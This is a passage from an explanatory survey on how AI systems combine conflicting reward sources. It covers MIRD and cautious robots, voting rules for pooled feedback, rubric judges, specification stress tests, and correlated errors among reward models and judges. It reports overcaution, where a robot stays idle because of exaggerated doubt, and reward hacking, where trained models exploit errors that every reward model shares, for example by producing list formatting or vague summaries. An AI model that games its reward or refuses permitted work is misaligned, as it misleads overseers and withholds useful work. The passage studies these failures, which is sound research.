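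Both theorems also describe noisily rational planners, and the inputs and the fitted reward must all use the same rationality parameter β. At β = 1, a planner that maximizes reward 1 in the three-option example picks A only 44% of the time and C 40% of the time, because C scores almost as well. MIRD then preserves this noisy behaviour, including vase-breaking. At β = 100, the planner almost never picks C. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a large enough β brings soft planning arbitrarily close to ordinary planning. In the cooking experiment, however, the robot evaluated the fitted rewards with ordinary planning, which the theorems cover only in the limit of large β.

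The second theorem is also about a robot that follows one reward from the distribution. It doesn't cover a robot that maximizes the average reward, since the best policy for the average may not be best for any of the rewards being averaged, as option C shows. It also doesn't cover the cautious robot, which may make dough and then stop. If Alice values both cake and toast but not dough, stopping there scores lower than following either input, at least until the robot learns more.

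### Seven methods compared

MIRD mixes only the two behaviours that the inputs produce, so it leaves out most recombined rewards. A variant called MIRD independent features (MIRD-IF) includes them by drawing a share for every recombined reward, simulating runs from all of them in those proportions, and fitting one reward to the result as before. The distribution then covers errors in single features, but the robot can no longer rely on everything the two inputs agree about. The number of recombinations also doubles with each feature on which the inputs differ, so five such features give 32 and 20 give more than a million.

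Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both versions with five simpler methods, all of which work directly on the weights. The table shows the strongest version of the informativeness requirement that each method meets, and whether it meets the other three requirements.

| Method | Resulting distribution | Informativeness | Recombined rewards | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
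| Additive | One reward, the weighted sum of the inputs | Medium | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | Normal distribution around the average of the inputs | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input mixtures | All weighted averages of the two inputs | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Recombination mixtures | All weighted averages of the recombined rewards | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Equal probability on each recombined reward | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
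| MIRD | Rewards fitted to mixtures of the two behaviours | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Rewards fitted to mixtures of all recombined behaviours | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method meets every requirement. The Gaussian method, which is the product rule with normally distributed errors, gives some probability to every region of reward space. It therefore includes every recombined reward but can't guarantee any behaviour. MIRD guarantees the behaviour that the inputs agree on, but it misses some intermediate trade-offs when the inputs conflict on more than one feature.

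The seven don't include the simplest distribution, which puts half the probability on each input. It would score the same as MIRD in this table. Its support contains only the two original behaviours, so it preserves whatever they share, and the even split makes it balanced. The floor from the second theorem also applies to it. MIRD's advantage over it must come from the fitted weights, which can place value on what the two behaviours share and don't depend directly on the scale of the inputs.

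### The cooking experiment

The researchers tested the methods in a small grid world with flour, dough, cake, avocado toast and pasta. The robot can move, cook or do nothing. It can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast. It can't reverse any of these steps, so making dough rules out pasta but keeps cake and toast available.

The robot used the option-value rule above with λ = 1, except where the researchers varied λ. Each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 2%, which gave the robot a mild reason not to wait. The researchers repeated each test with five random seeds. The robot could not ask questions, so the tests only show whether it stopped in the right place.

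In one setting, both inputs were confident and wanted different things:

| | Cake | Toast | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Two of the four recombined rewards are the inputs. The third gives both cake and toast a weight of 3, and the fourth gives them both 0, which leaves pasta as the best dish. If each source has overrated its own favourite, the fourth reward is the true one, so the robot should leave the flour alone. It did so with the Gaussian method, recombination mixtures, uniform points and MIRD-IF. With MIRD and input mixtures it made dough, and with the additive method it went on to make a finished dish.

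A simplified calculation shows why the robot leaves the flour unused. Suppose each recombined reward has a probability of one quarter and a finished dish scores 1. Cake is then worth 1.5 on average, and waiting one step reduces that by 2%, or 0.03. Making dough loses nothing under the three rewards that favour cake or toast, but it loses 1 point under the reward that favours pasta, so its impact is 0.25. The robot therefore waits at λ = 1, but it would make dough if λ were below 0.12.

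With input mixtures, the weights on cake and toast always add up to 3, so one of them is at least 1.5 and pasta is never the best option. Making dough then has no impact. MIRD gives the same result because no simulated run contains pasta, so no fitted reward favours it.

Under the strong version of the informativeness requirement, every reward in the distribution must preserve whatever the two inputs' behaviours agree on. Neither input leads the robot to make pasta, so no reward in the distribution can lead it to make pasta either. The robot should therefore make dough, which is useful for both cake and toast, and the methods that kept the flour now fail. No method can satisfy both requirements on these inputs, because the reward that favours pasta would have to be both in the support and outside it.

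Which action is better depends on the kind of mistake behind the conflict. If the sources contain independent errors about single features, the robot should keep the flour. If each source leads to good behaviour for some real task, making dough is safe. The strong version also ignores the sources' agreement that pasta is worth something. It uses only the behaviour each source leads to, which never includes making pasta because each source gives some other option a higher reward.

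### When the Gaussian method refuses to bake

In another setting, the two input rewards agreed. The researchers wrote one that gave cake a weight of 1 and everything else 0. They inferred the other from the state of the kitchen, using the method of Shah and colleagues. The kitchen already contained a cake, which a person had probably made, so the inferred weight was about 0.1 for cake and nearly zero for everything else. Both rewards favour making another cake, and six of the seven methods led to that behaviour.

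The Gaussian method left the robot idle. It assumed that each input had an error with a standard deviation of 1, so the posterior for the cake weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This left about a 22% chance that the weight was below zero and cakes were bad. The cautious robot avoided baking to keep the option of a kitchen with no more cakes. In the simplified terms used above, the loss from waiting one step is about 0.01, while the average loss from an unwanted cake is about 0.09.

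This failure depends on the assumed size of the errors, though. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, the posterior's standard deviation would be 0.07, zero would be almost eight standard deviations from the mean, and this reason not to bake would disappear. The more basic problem is that the posterior is equally wide whether the inputs agree or conflict, as in the earlier example with two curves. The same assumed error size can therefore produce needless doubt in one kitchen and false confidence in another.

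### The balance test

The last test varied the strength of one source. One input gave toast a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The other valued only cake, with a weight that ranged from 0.01 to 0.7. The researchers also varied λ between 0.01 and 5. They wanted the robot to make dough and then stop, because either dish might be the right one.

The additive method always made toast because its single reward leaves no uncertainty about toast being worth more. MIRD and MIRD-IF let toast overwhelm cake least often. The simpler methods keep the original numbers, so if cake is worth only 0.01, losing the chance to make it adds little to the penalty. MIRD instead runs the policy for each input and fits new weights to the behaviour, so a reward of 0.01 for cake leads to the same cakes as a reward of 1, provided the simulated planner is rational enough to act on it. Even with β = 100,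 a planner making a single choice between a cake worth 0.01 and nothing picks the cake only 73% of the time.

MIRD and MIRD-IF sometimes did nothing instead of making dough. If all the simulated runs in a draw make toast, the fitting step may assign a negative weight to cake and dough as well as a positive weight to toast. A robot that tries to avoid scoring badly under such a reward avoids making dough. So the fitted weights do not always reflect the inputs, neither of which penalized dough.

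MIRD was also more robust than MIRD-IF. Of the four recombinations of cake and toast weights, one favours cake, two favour toast and one favours neither, so adding recombinations tilts the distribution towards toast. With these inputs, uniform points puts half its probability on rewards that favour toast and only a quarter on rewards that favour cake, which casts some doubt on its full mark for balance in the table.

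### Another way to widen belief

MIRD needs two finished reward functions before it can respond to a conflict. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that widens its uncertainty earlier, while it is still interpreting a person's input. The robot treats β as unknown and infers it together with the reward. If no candidate reward explains the input well, the inferred β is low for all of them, and the input barely changes the robot's belief.

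Suppose Alice picks cake six times out of ten, and one candidate rates cake one point higher than toast while the other rates toast one point higher than cake. At a fixed β of 5, her ten choices give odds of about 22,000 to 1 for cake. The β that best fits a 60% preference is only 0.41, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1.

Bobu and colleagues applied the method to a seven-joint robot arm, using demonstrations and physical corrections. In one scenario, a person keeps pushing the arm down so that it carries a cup closer to the table, but none of the robot's candidate rewards includes distance from the table. A robot with a fixed β would attribute the push to a feature that those rewards do include. A robot that infers β can detect that its candidate rewards don't explain the push.

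This approach needs no second source and no calibration task with a known reward, but it detects a failure only when every candidate explains the person's input poorly. Bobu and colleagues warn that a person may want something outside the candidate set while one of the candidates still explains the input fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing feature for slight noise. This will happen more often when the set of candidates is more expressive. A method that learns from Alice's choices may fit them perfectly and still be wrong about why she made them. Comparing what it learned with a second source, such as what she says, can expose the error.

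### Limits and later work

The 2021 analysis covers only two sources, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. MIRD takes single reward functions as inputs, so it doesn't account for how much evidence supports each one unless a designer adjusts the Beta distribution by hand. The experiments used only one toy kitchen environment. Each reward in the distribution has to be fitted separately by solving the planning problem repeatedly, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say this could require too much computation in realistic environments.

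Later methods handle more sources and more complex rewards, but they don't increase uncertainty about the reward when sources conflict. MAVRL, by Baur and colleagues, makes it computationally practical to learn neural-network rewards from four kinds of feedback, but it still combines the sources with the product rule.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) criticizes the 2021 method as computationally demanding and limited to linear rewards in small environments whose states can all be listed. Its algorithm, LEOPARD, turns every piece of feedback into a ranking. For example, a good demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done so far, and a failed one ranks below it. LEOPARD trains one neural network to reproduce all the rankings. In four simulated tasks with both comparisons and good demonstrations, it did better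 than two earlier methods. But it produces a single reward, with no distribution that could show whether the sources conflict. Brown and colleagues prove that if the training loss falls below log 2, the learned reward agrees with every ranking. If two rankings contradict each other, the loss can never fall that low, so a high loss could be a sign of conflict, though it could also mean that training hasn't finished.

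Using a neural network in MIRD itself would weaken its guarantees. Gleave and Toyer note that the fitting method still seems to work well in practice with non-linear rewards, but it is no longer justified as a way to match feature totals, and both theorems above depend on that match.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) presents a more recent method that, like the cautious robot, changes its behaviour in response to disagreement. It trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, collects several human ratings, and lowers an action's score when the networks disagree or the ratings vary. The method scales to neural networks, but it discounts uncertain actions whether or not they are reversible, so it doesn't protect option value directly. It also assumes that the error in the reward is never large where the uncertainty is small, an assumption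 that fails when all the raters share a mistake.

The 2021 researchers named active learning, in which the system chooses its own questions, as the main task for future work, and that work is still unfinished. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for features that the demonstrations give little information about and asks the person about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose which comparisons to request. Both look for gaps in what people have taught, whereas the 2021 problem is a conflict between two sources that each seem clear. Nobody seems to have tested whether the MIRD distribution is a good starting point for questions. It may not be, because MIRD assigns zero probability to some compromises that Alice might choose if the robot asked her.

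## Fourth view, leave the conflict open until someone settles it

The earlier approaches all let a system decide for itself what to do when its sources conflict, even if it only decides to be careful. People who hold the fourth view think the system often shouldn't make that decision. More evidence can't settle a normative conflict, like that of the smoker who wishes to quit, or a conflict between people who want different things. Someone has to make a value judgement, and a system that makes it without telling the people affected takes the choice away from them.

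This matters only if such conflicts are common. If nearly all disagreement were noise, leaving it open would waste everyone's time.

### Disagreement that more data won't remove

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,649 US adults to choose between two AI assistant responses in each of ten scenarios, one for each pairing of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user with little savings and no other job wants a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The assistant can write the letter as requested, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the user's savings and job prospects, which the researchers class as helpfulness.

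Participants answered every scenario twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. In the scenario about honesty and equity, 26.7% of them changed their choice, compared with only 11.5% in the resignation scenario. On average, the same person took 9 seconds longer on scenarios where they switched than on ones where they didn't, so the switching seems to reflect difficult choices more than carelessness.

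The people who gave the same answer both times still disagreed with each other, so random slips can't explain much of the disagreement. The majority never exceeded 74%, and in six of the ten scenarios it was below 60%.

The evidence that each person lacks a single reward function is weaker. Of the 504 participants who answered all ten scenarios consistently, only 22.6% made choices that fit a fixed ranking of the five values, but random choices would fit one just 11.7% of the time. The scenarios also differ in how much of each value is at stake, so a person who gives each value a fixed weight could still make choices that fit no ranking.

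The researchers gave the same scenarios to 23 language models. In the resignation scenario, 64% of people wanted the assistant to go through the user's finances first, and the models chose this 98% of the time. In a scenario about a satirical sketch, 74% of people put autonomy first, but the models did so only 30% of the time. In four of the five scenarios where the models agreed with most people, they chose the majority's option 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 57% to 72% of people. So models already settle these conflicts, and far more one-sidedly than people do. The sample is American and the researchers picked the scenarios, so the exact shares would probably differ with other people or scenarios.

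### How pooled comparisons settle a conflict

Developers settle part of the conflict when they train a reward model on comparisons pooled from many people. They usually fit it with the noisily rational formula, as if one person had given all the answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared opinion. But the 73% win rate that earlier put toast one point above cake could also come from a population in which 73% of people always choose toast, 27% always choose cake, and nobody is close to indifferent.

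Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the reward model learns in such cases. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects an answer but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who is answering. They proved that the learned reward then ranks options by their Borda count, after an old voting rule:

Borda count of an option = its average share of wins in comparisons with the other options

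The result holds because, at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the option's actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted rate rises with the option's reward, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every option any score, so real reward models match the result only approximately.

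Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points, including it gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user on average. But users prefer responses that include it in only 20% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

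The researchers proved that no training method can always recover average benefits from comparisons alone, because an answer records which option someone prefers but not how much they care. If hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every option, though, the Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if it means catering to the most extreme users.

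Adding a paraphrase of one answer can change which answer the Borda count ranks first, another weakness that Halpern and colleagues consider especially relevant to language models. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, and we add a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds slightly worse than Y. X beats both versions 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. Y beats X 40% of the time and the paraphrase every time, so its average is 70%, and it now ranks first even though nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed.

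Hidden context can also come from the instructions annotators receive. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators picked the more helpful response and others picked the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness data did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on the pooled data did so 25.1% of the time, which reflects a balance between the two goals that no one had chosen.

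Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the pooled data. This drop revealed the conflict even though the model wasn't given the instruction each annotator had followed.

### Choosing the voting rule openly

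If training amounts to an election, developers could at least choose the voting rule on purpose. This is the proposal of Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They want developers to draw on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, when they decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. Their example has 23 voters and three options:

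| Ranking, best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the majority preference between each pair. Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Because these majorities form a cycle, the rule drops the narrowest one, A over B, and B wins.

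The Borda count also gives voters a reason to lie about their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If two of the nine voters who rank B first falsely rank C last, C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with 24.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining rankings must violate at least one of a few reasonable-looking conditions, unless one person's ranking always prevails. Choosing a rule is therefore also a value judgement, but people can see it and argue about it before it takes effect.

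### When a verdict has support

A voting rule still produces a winner every time. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (November 2026), Pan, Xia and colleagues propose a formal rule for when a system should not pick one. They study language models that judge responses against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A rubric often doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so picking a winner can require an extra assumption. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a model picks a winner without stating that assumption.

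In one example, a user asks how to get to campus. Response A mentions walking and the bus, and notes that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

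A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, and so is every mixture of them.

To apply the rule, let xₖ be A's score minus B's score on criterion k, and let wₖ be the weight of that criterion. The possible gaps between the two responses form an interval:

[minimum over permitted weightings of Σ wₖxₖ, maximum over permitted weightings of Σ wₖxₖ]

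A wins only if the whole interval is above zero, and B wins only if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise there is no verdict. In the campus example, the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40, so the rubric supports neither response. If someone then requires the first two criteria to carry at least 60% of the weight, the interval becomes 0.20 to 0.40 and A wins, with that requirement recorded as the deciding assumption.

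Pan and colleagues prove that permitting more weightings can remove a verdict but never reverse one. They also prove that any other rule that decides more cases will sometimes pick a winner that a permitted weighting doesn't favour.

In the same calculation for Alice's breakfast, toast beats cake by 4.2 points under the weights from her words and loses by 3.4 under the weights from her choices. If every mixture of the two sets of weights is allowed, toast's lead ranges from −3.4 to 4.2, so the robot can't rank the two foods. The weighted sum favoured toast. Multiplying one source's weights by ten would lengthen one side of the interval but not change its sign, so the differences in scale that distort a sum don't affect the result here.

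The rule still requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide which weightings are permitted, and that decision can largely determine the result. If the range is very wide, almost every real choice stays open, and narrowing it far enough turns the rule into a weighted sum. The rule also assumes that a gain on one criterion can always make up for a loss on another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that absolute prohibitions and strict priorities need separate rules.

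### Do language models leave conflicts open?

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of responses to simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers. Each response is judged on five pass-or-fail criteria. In 1,345 pairs, each response is better than the other on at least one criterion. In the rest, either one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, or the two are equal on all five.

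In the main test, the models received a correct list of which response was better on each criterion, so they didn't have to read the responses. An explicit rule let them name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The instructions banned them from inventing weights or priorities and from counting how many criteria each response won.

Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every easy pair correctly. But they named unsupported winners in many of the 1,345 conflicts, with rates from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

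Some of these choices depended only on which response came first, so the researchers swapped the labels and looked for conflicts in which a model picked the same response both times. The models made 577 such choices, and all of them went to the response that won more criteria, even though the instructions banned majority rule.

The problem nearly disappeared when models could write out their reasoning before answering. Three such models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on a related test that covered every possible combination of the five criteria. So the models in the main test failed mostly at carrying out instructions, and stronger models can avoid this.

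Models do less well without an explicit rule. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model with reasoning, read the actual responses for 200 of the conflicts, with the responses shown in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the instructions left the trade-offs unspecified, it named one in 176 of 400 cases, although its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176 cases, it did not state the assumption it used. The answer format also changed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

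Even a perfect rule depends on the scores that go into it. The researchers took 23 real comparisons in which four human raters agreed on how the responses differed, and each response was better on at least one criterion. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 25 of 29. Both models followed the rule correctly, but they had scored the criteria differently from the raters, and their scores showed no conflict.

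### Who decides when written principles conflict

Developers also write principles for how their models should behave, but these principles don't settle the conflicts between them. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a principle can be clear and still leave open what it requires in a particular case, or how much weight it should get against another principle. Someone has to make that judgement, and a dataset that records only which response won doesn't show how they made it.

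Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often principles conflict. They took 21 principles from an earlier public consultation, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o judge which of two responses each principle favoured. In two datasets of human preferences about safety, at least two principles favoured different responses in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the principles either agreed or favoured neither response. The figure depends on the list, because adding principles tends to create more conflicts. It also depends on GPT-4o's judgments, and the researchers concede that judging even one principle can take discretion.

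The annotator decides those conflicts. Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle won and turned the results into ratings similar to those of chess players. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, annotators gave top priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, and no principle won every time.

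Reward models trained on this data learned a similar order. Two of them ranked 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. But the language models trained with those reward models differed from the annotators on 71% and 44% of pairs, about the same as before the training. The annotators' priorities seem to have been lost in this last step. However, the researchers measured a language model's priorities by asking it to choose between two fixed responses, and Razeghi warns that such tests can miss what a model does when it writes its own.

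Buyl and colleagues quote an early account by Anthropic of how it trained its model Claude. For each comparison, the model drew one principle at random from the list and judged the responses by it. When two principles conflicted, the draw determined the label. The principle is a hidden context in the sense described above, so a reward model trained on the pooled labels would rank responses by something close to a Borda count over principles.

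Buyl and colleagues compare annotators with judges, who also have to weigh principles against each other. Unlike annotators, judges give reasons, follow precedent and can have their rulings overturned. An annotator clicks on a response, and a model trained on that choice can repeat it across millions of conversations.

### Finding conflicts in the specification

It would be better to find these conflicts before annotators or models settle them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) developed a large-scale test for this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and sampled 150,000 pairs. Language models then wrote user requests that forced a trade-off between the two values in a pair, and versions in which the user favours one of them. In one request, a user asks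 for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger of the two. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the result if half the models score 2 and half score 5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

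Models trained on a clear specification should behave alike, so disagreement among them may point to a fault in the specification. Zhang and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models, using OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. They looked for scenarios in which all five models failed to comply. If five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them.

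All five failed in 1.1% of random scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the second group, the rate rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. So disagreement is a useful clue, but even where it was highest, about nine in ten scenarios did not show this sign of a fault.

The rates also depend on who judges compliance. Three language models decided by majority vote, and their agreement was only moderate (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If one model's objection had been enough, the 9.7% rate would have been 49.4%. Many of these objections came from different readings of the text. For example, when a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution, one judge found no false statements in the answer, while another counted the omission of evolution as an inaccuracy.

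*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) objects to this method on two grounds. Models may disagree because of differences in their training or ability, even if the specification is fine. They may also all resolve a contradiction in the same way, which leaves no disagreement to find. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples supports the second point. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec also told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The compliance check caught this case, which would have been missed by looking only for disagreement.

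The October 2026 paper by Xie and colleagues checks the text directly. Their method, VeriSpec, has three steps:

1. Split the specification into separate rules, each with the situation it applies to, the behaviour it requires, its level of authority, and any examples or exceptions that affect its meaning.
2. Group related rules that have the same authority. Conflicts between levels don't need checking, because the Model Spec already gives the higher level priority.
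3. Ask a language model to look for contradictions in each group. It has to describe a concrete situation in which two rules apply, show that no response could satisfy both, and explain why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict.

The August 2026 version of the Model Spec yielded 405 rules in 32 groups. VeriSpec reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them, at a cost of $11.12 each. Without the demand for proof in the third step, the model reported 221 contradictions in the same groups, of which only three were real.

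In one confirmed case, a developer's program asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

VeriSpec can't replace the behavioural tests. It looks only for contradictions between rules, while Zhang and colleagues also found vague passages. Nobody knows how many contradictions it missed, and people had to reject eight of its 13 reports.

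### Acting before anyone has settled it

An assistant has to reply to the student who asks about paying for college, whether or not anyone has decided how to weigh richer users against poorer ones. Saying nothing would hurt the students who need the grant, so it would not be neutral. Dropping undecided cases from training, as GD²PO does with contested responses, isn't neutral either.

Pan and colleagues answer that someone can declare a partial trade-off in advance. In one of their tests, people rated conversations on four criteria: task performance, communication style, interaction and safety. The researchers required each criterion to carry 20% to 40% of the weight. If one response wins on three criteria and loses on the fourth, its smallest possible lead is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it wins. If it wins on two, loses on one and ties on one, its lead could be as small as 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, so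 the conflict stays open.

A second version let safety have up to 55% of the weight. A response that is better on everything except safety could then be behind by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so it no longer wins automatically. This protects safety without deciding every case in its favour. Declared trade-offs carry some risk. Under the first version, the newly decided cases went against the raters' overall judgement 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for cases that needed no trade-off.

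When nobody has said how to make a trade-off, the system needs a safe default. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious default that judges each response by the low end of its range of possible scores. With one version of their method, this reduced the rate at which the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, and the model was just as accurate about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. This default is also a value judgement, because a low score on the most pessimistic view is nearly enough to reject a response. That is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for requests for satirical sketches.

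Many conflicts in conversation have a simpler solution. Razeghi writes that instead of answering an unclear request outright, a system can ask a question, give a tentative answer, offer a limited alternative or refuse. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules that elect several winners, so that a reply to a controversial question could list a few answers that represent what different people want. The college assistant could mention the Pell Grant in one line and let the student decide whether to read more. Richer students lose only a few seconds, and the option stays open for those who need it, much as the cooking robot made dough when both cake and toast were still possible.

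Leaving the conflict open doesn't work when a choice is urgent and irreversible, because any action settles the conflict for good. Someone has to set the priority beforehand. Razeghi wants developers to record, as a court does, why one principle overrode another, so that others can review the decision and change it for the next case.

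## How far agreement between sources can be trusted

All four views let a system act with less hesitation where its sources agree, but they imply different levels of trust in that agreement. The product rule increases the system's confidence, a weighted sum leaves the agreement unchanged, and the strong informativeness requirement treats it as settled. Relying on agreement saves people from answering many questions when the sources are right, but when they are wrong, as with the cast-iron pan that both would wash with soap, the system doesn't ask anyone.

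### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (81 ÷ 82).

Now suppose that half the time the two sources are right or wrong together because a shared cause, such as a misunderstanding, affects both what Alice says and what she does. Both are then wrong on 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% of matters. They agree on 91%, and when they agree, they are right 85.5 ÷ 91 = 94.0% of the time.

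| How often the sources share a draw | Sources agree | Agreement is right | Unnoticed errors per 1,000 agreed matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82% | 98.8% | 12 |
| Half the time | 91% | 94.0% | 60 |
| Always | 100% | 90.0% | 100 |

Sources that share more mistakes also agree more often, so a system that asks only about disagreements would ask less as agreement became less trustworthy. It would ask about 180 of every 1,000 matters in the first case, 90 in the second and none in the third.

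The rate of disagreement doesn't reliably show how far to trust agreement either. Two sources that disagree on 9% of matters could each be right 90% of the time and share half their draws, or they could be independent and each right 95% of the time. When they agree, they would be wrong about 60 times in 1,000 in the first case and two or three times in 1,000 in the second. Telling these cases apart requires checking the answers against something outside both sources.

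### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from AI evaluators. A language model trained on a learned reward can score highly by exploiting errors in that reward without improving, which researchers call reward hacking. A natural defence is to train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that they make different errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this defence in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The models disagreed much more about responses that a search had picked for their high reward, especially models from different pretraining runs.

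Averaging reward models helped in one test, where a system used them to pick the best of several summaries and a larger reward model compared its picks with ordinary summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with the average of five from separate pretraining runs.

Some errors survived because every member of the ensemble made them. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of its answers in list format to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training a model to write high-quality summaries doubled their length. When the training was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false. Penalizing disagreement between members can't prevent these errors, since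 the members agree.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes responses far from the human data, into areas where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, a good record of agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence about the unusual cases that an optimizer finds.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much error language models share when they act as judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, 100 people had given their own answers, and a judge was wrong if it differed from the human majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

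effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

With a correlation of 0.39 between judges, a panel of nine has 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective votes, and a panel of any size would have at most 2.6. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. In a separate test of picking the better of two responses, nine judges were worth only 2.0 independent votes, even though the panel was right 92.7% of the time.

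A group of ten people was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of items, so people seem about twice as independent as the models. But this comparison overstates people's independence, because the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

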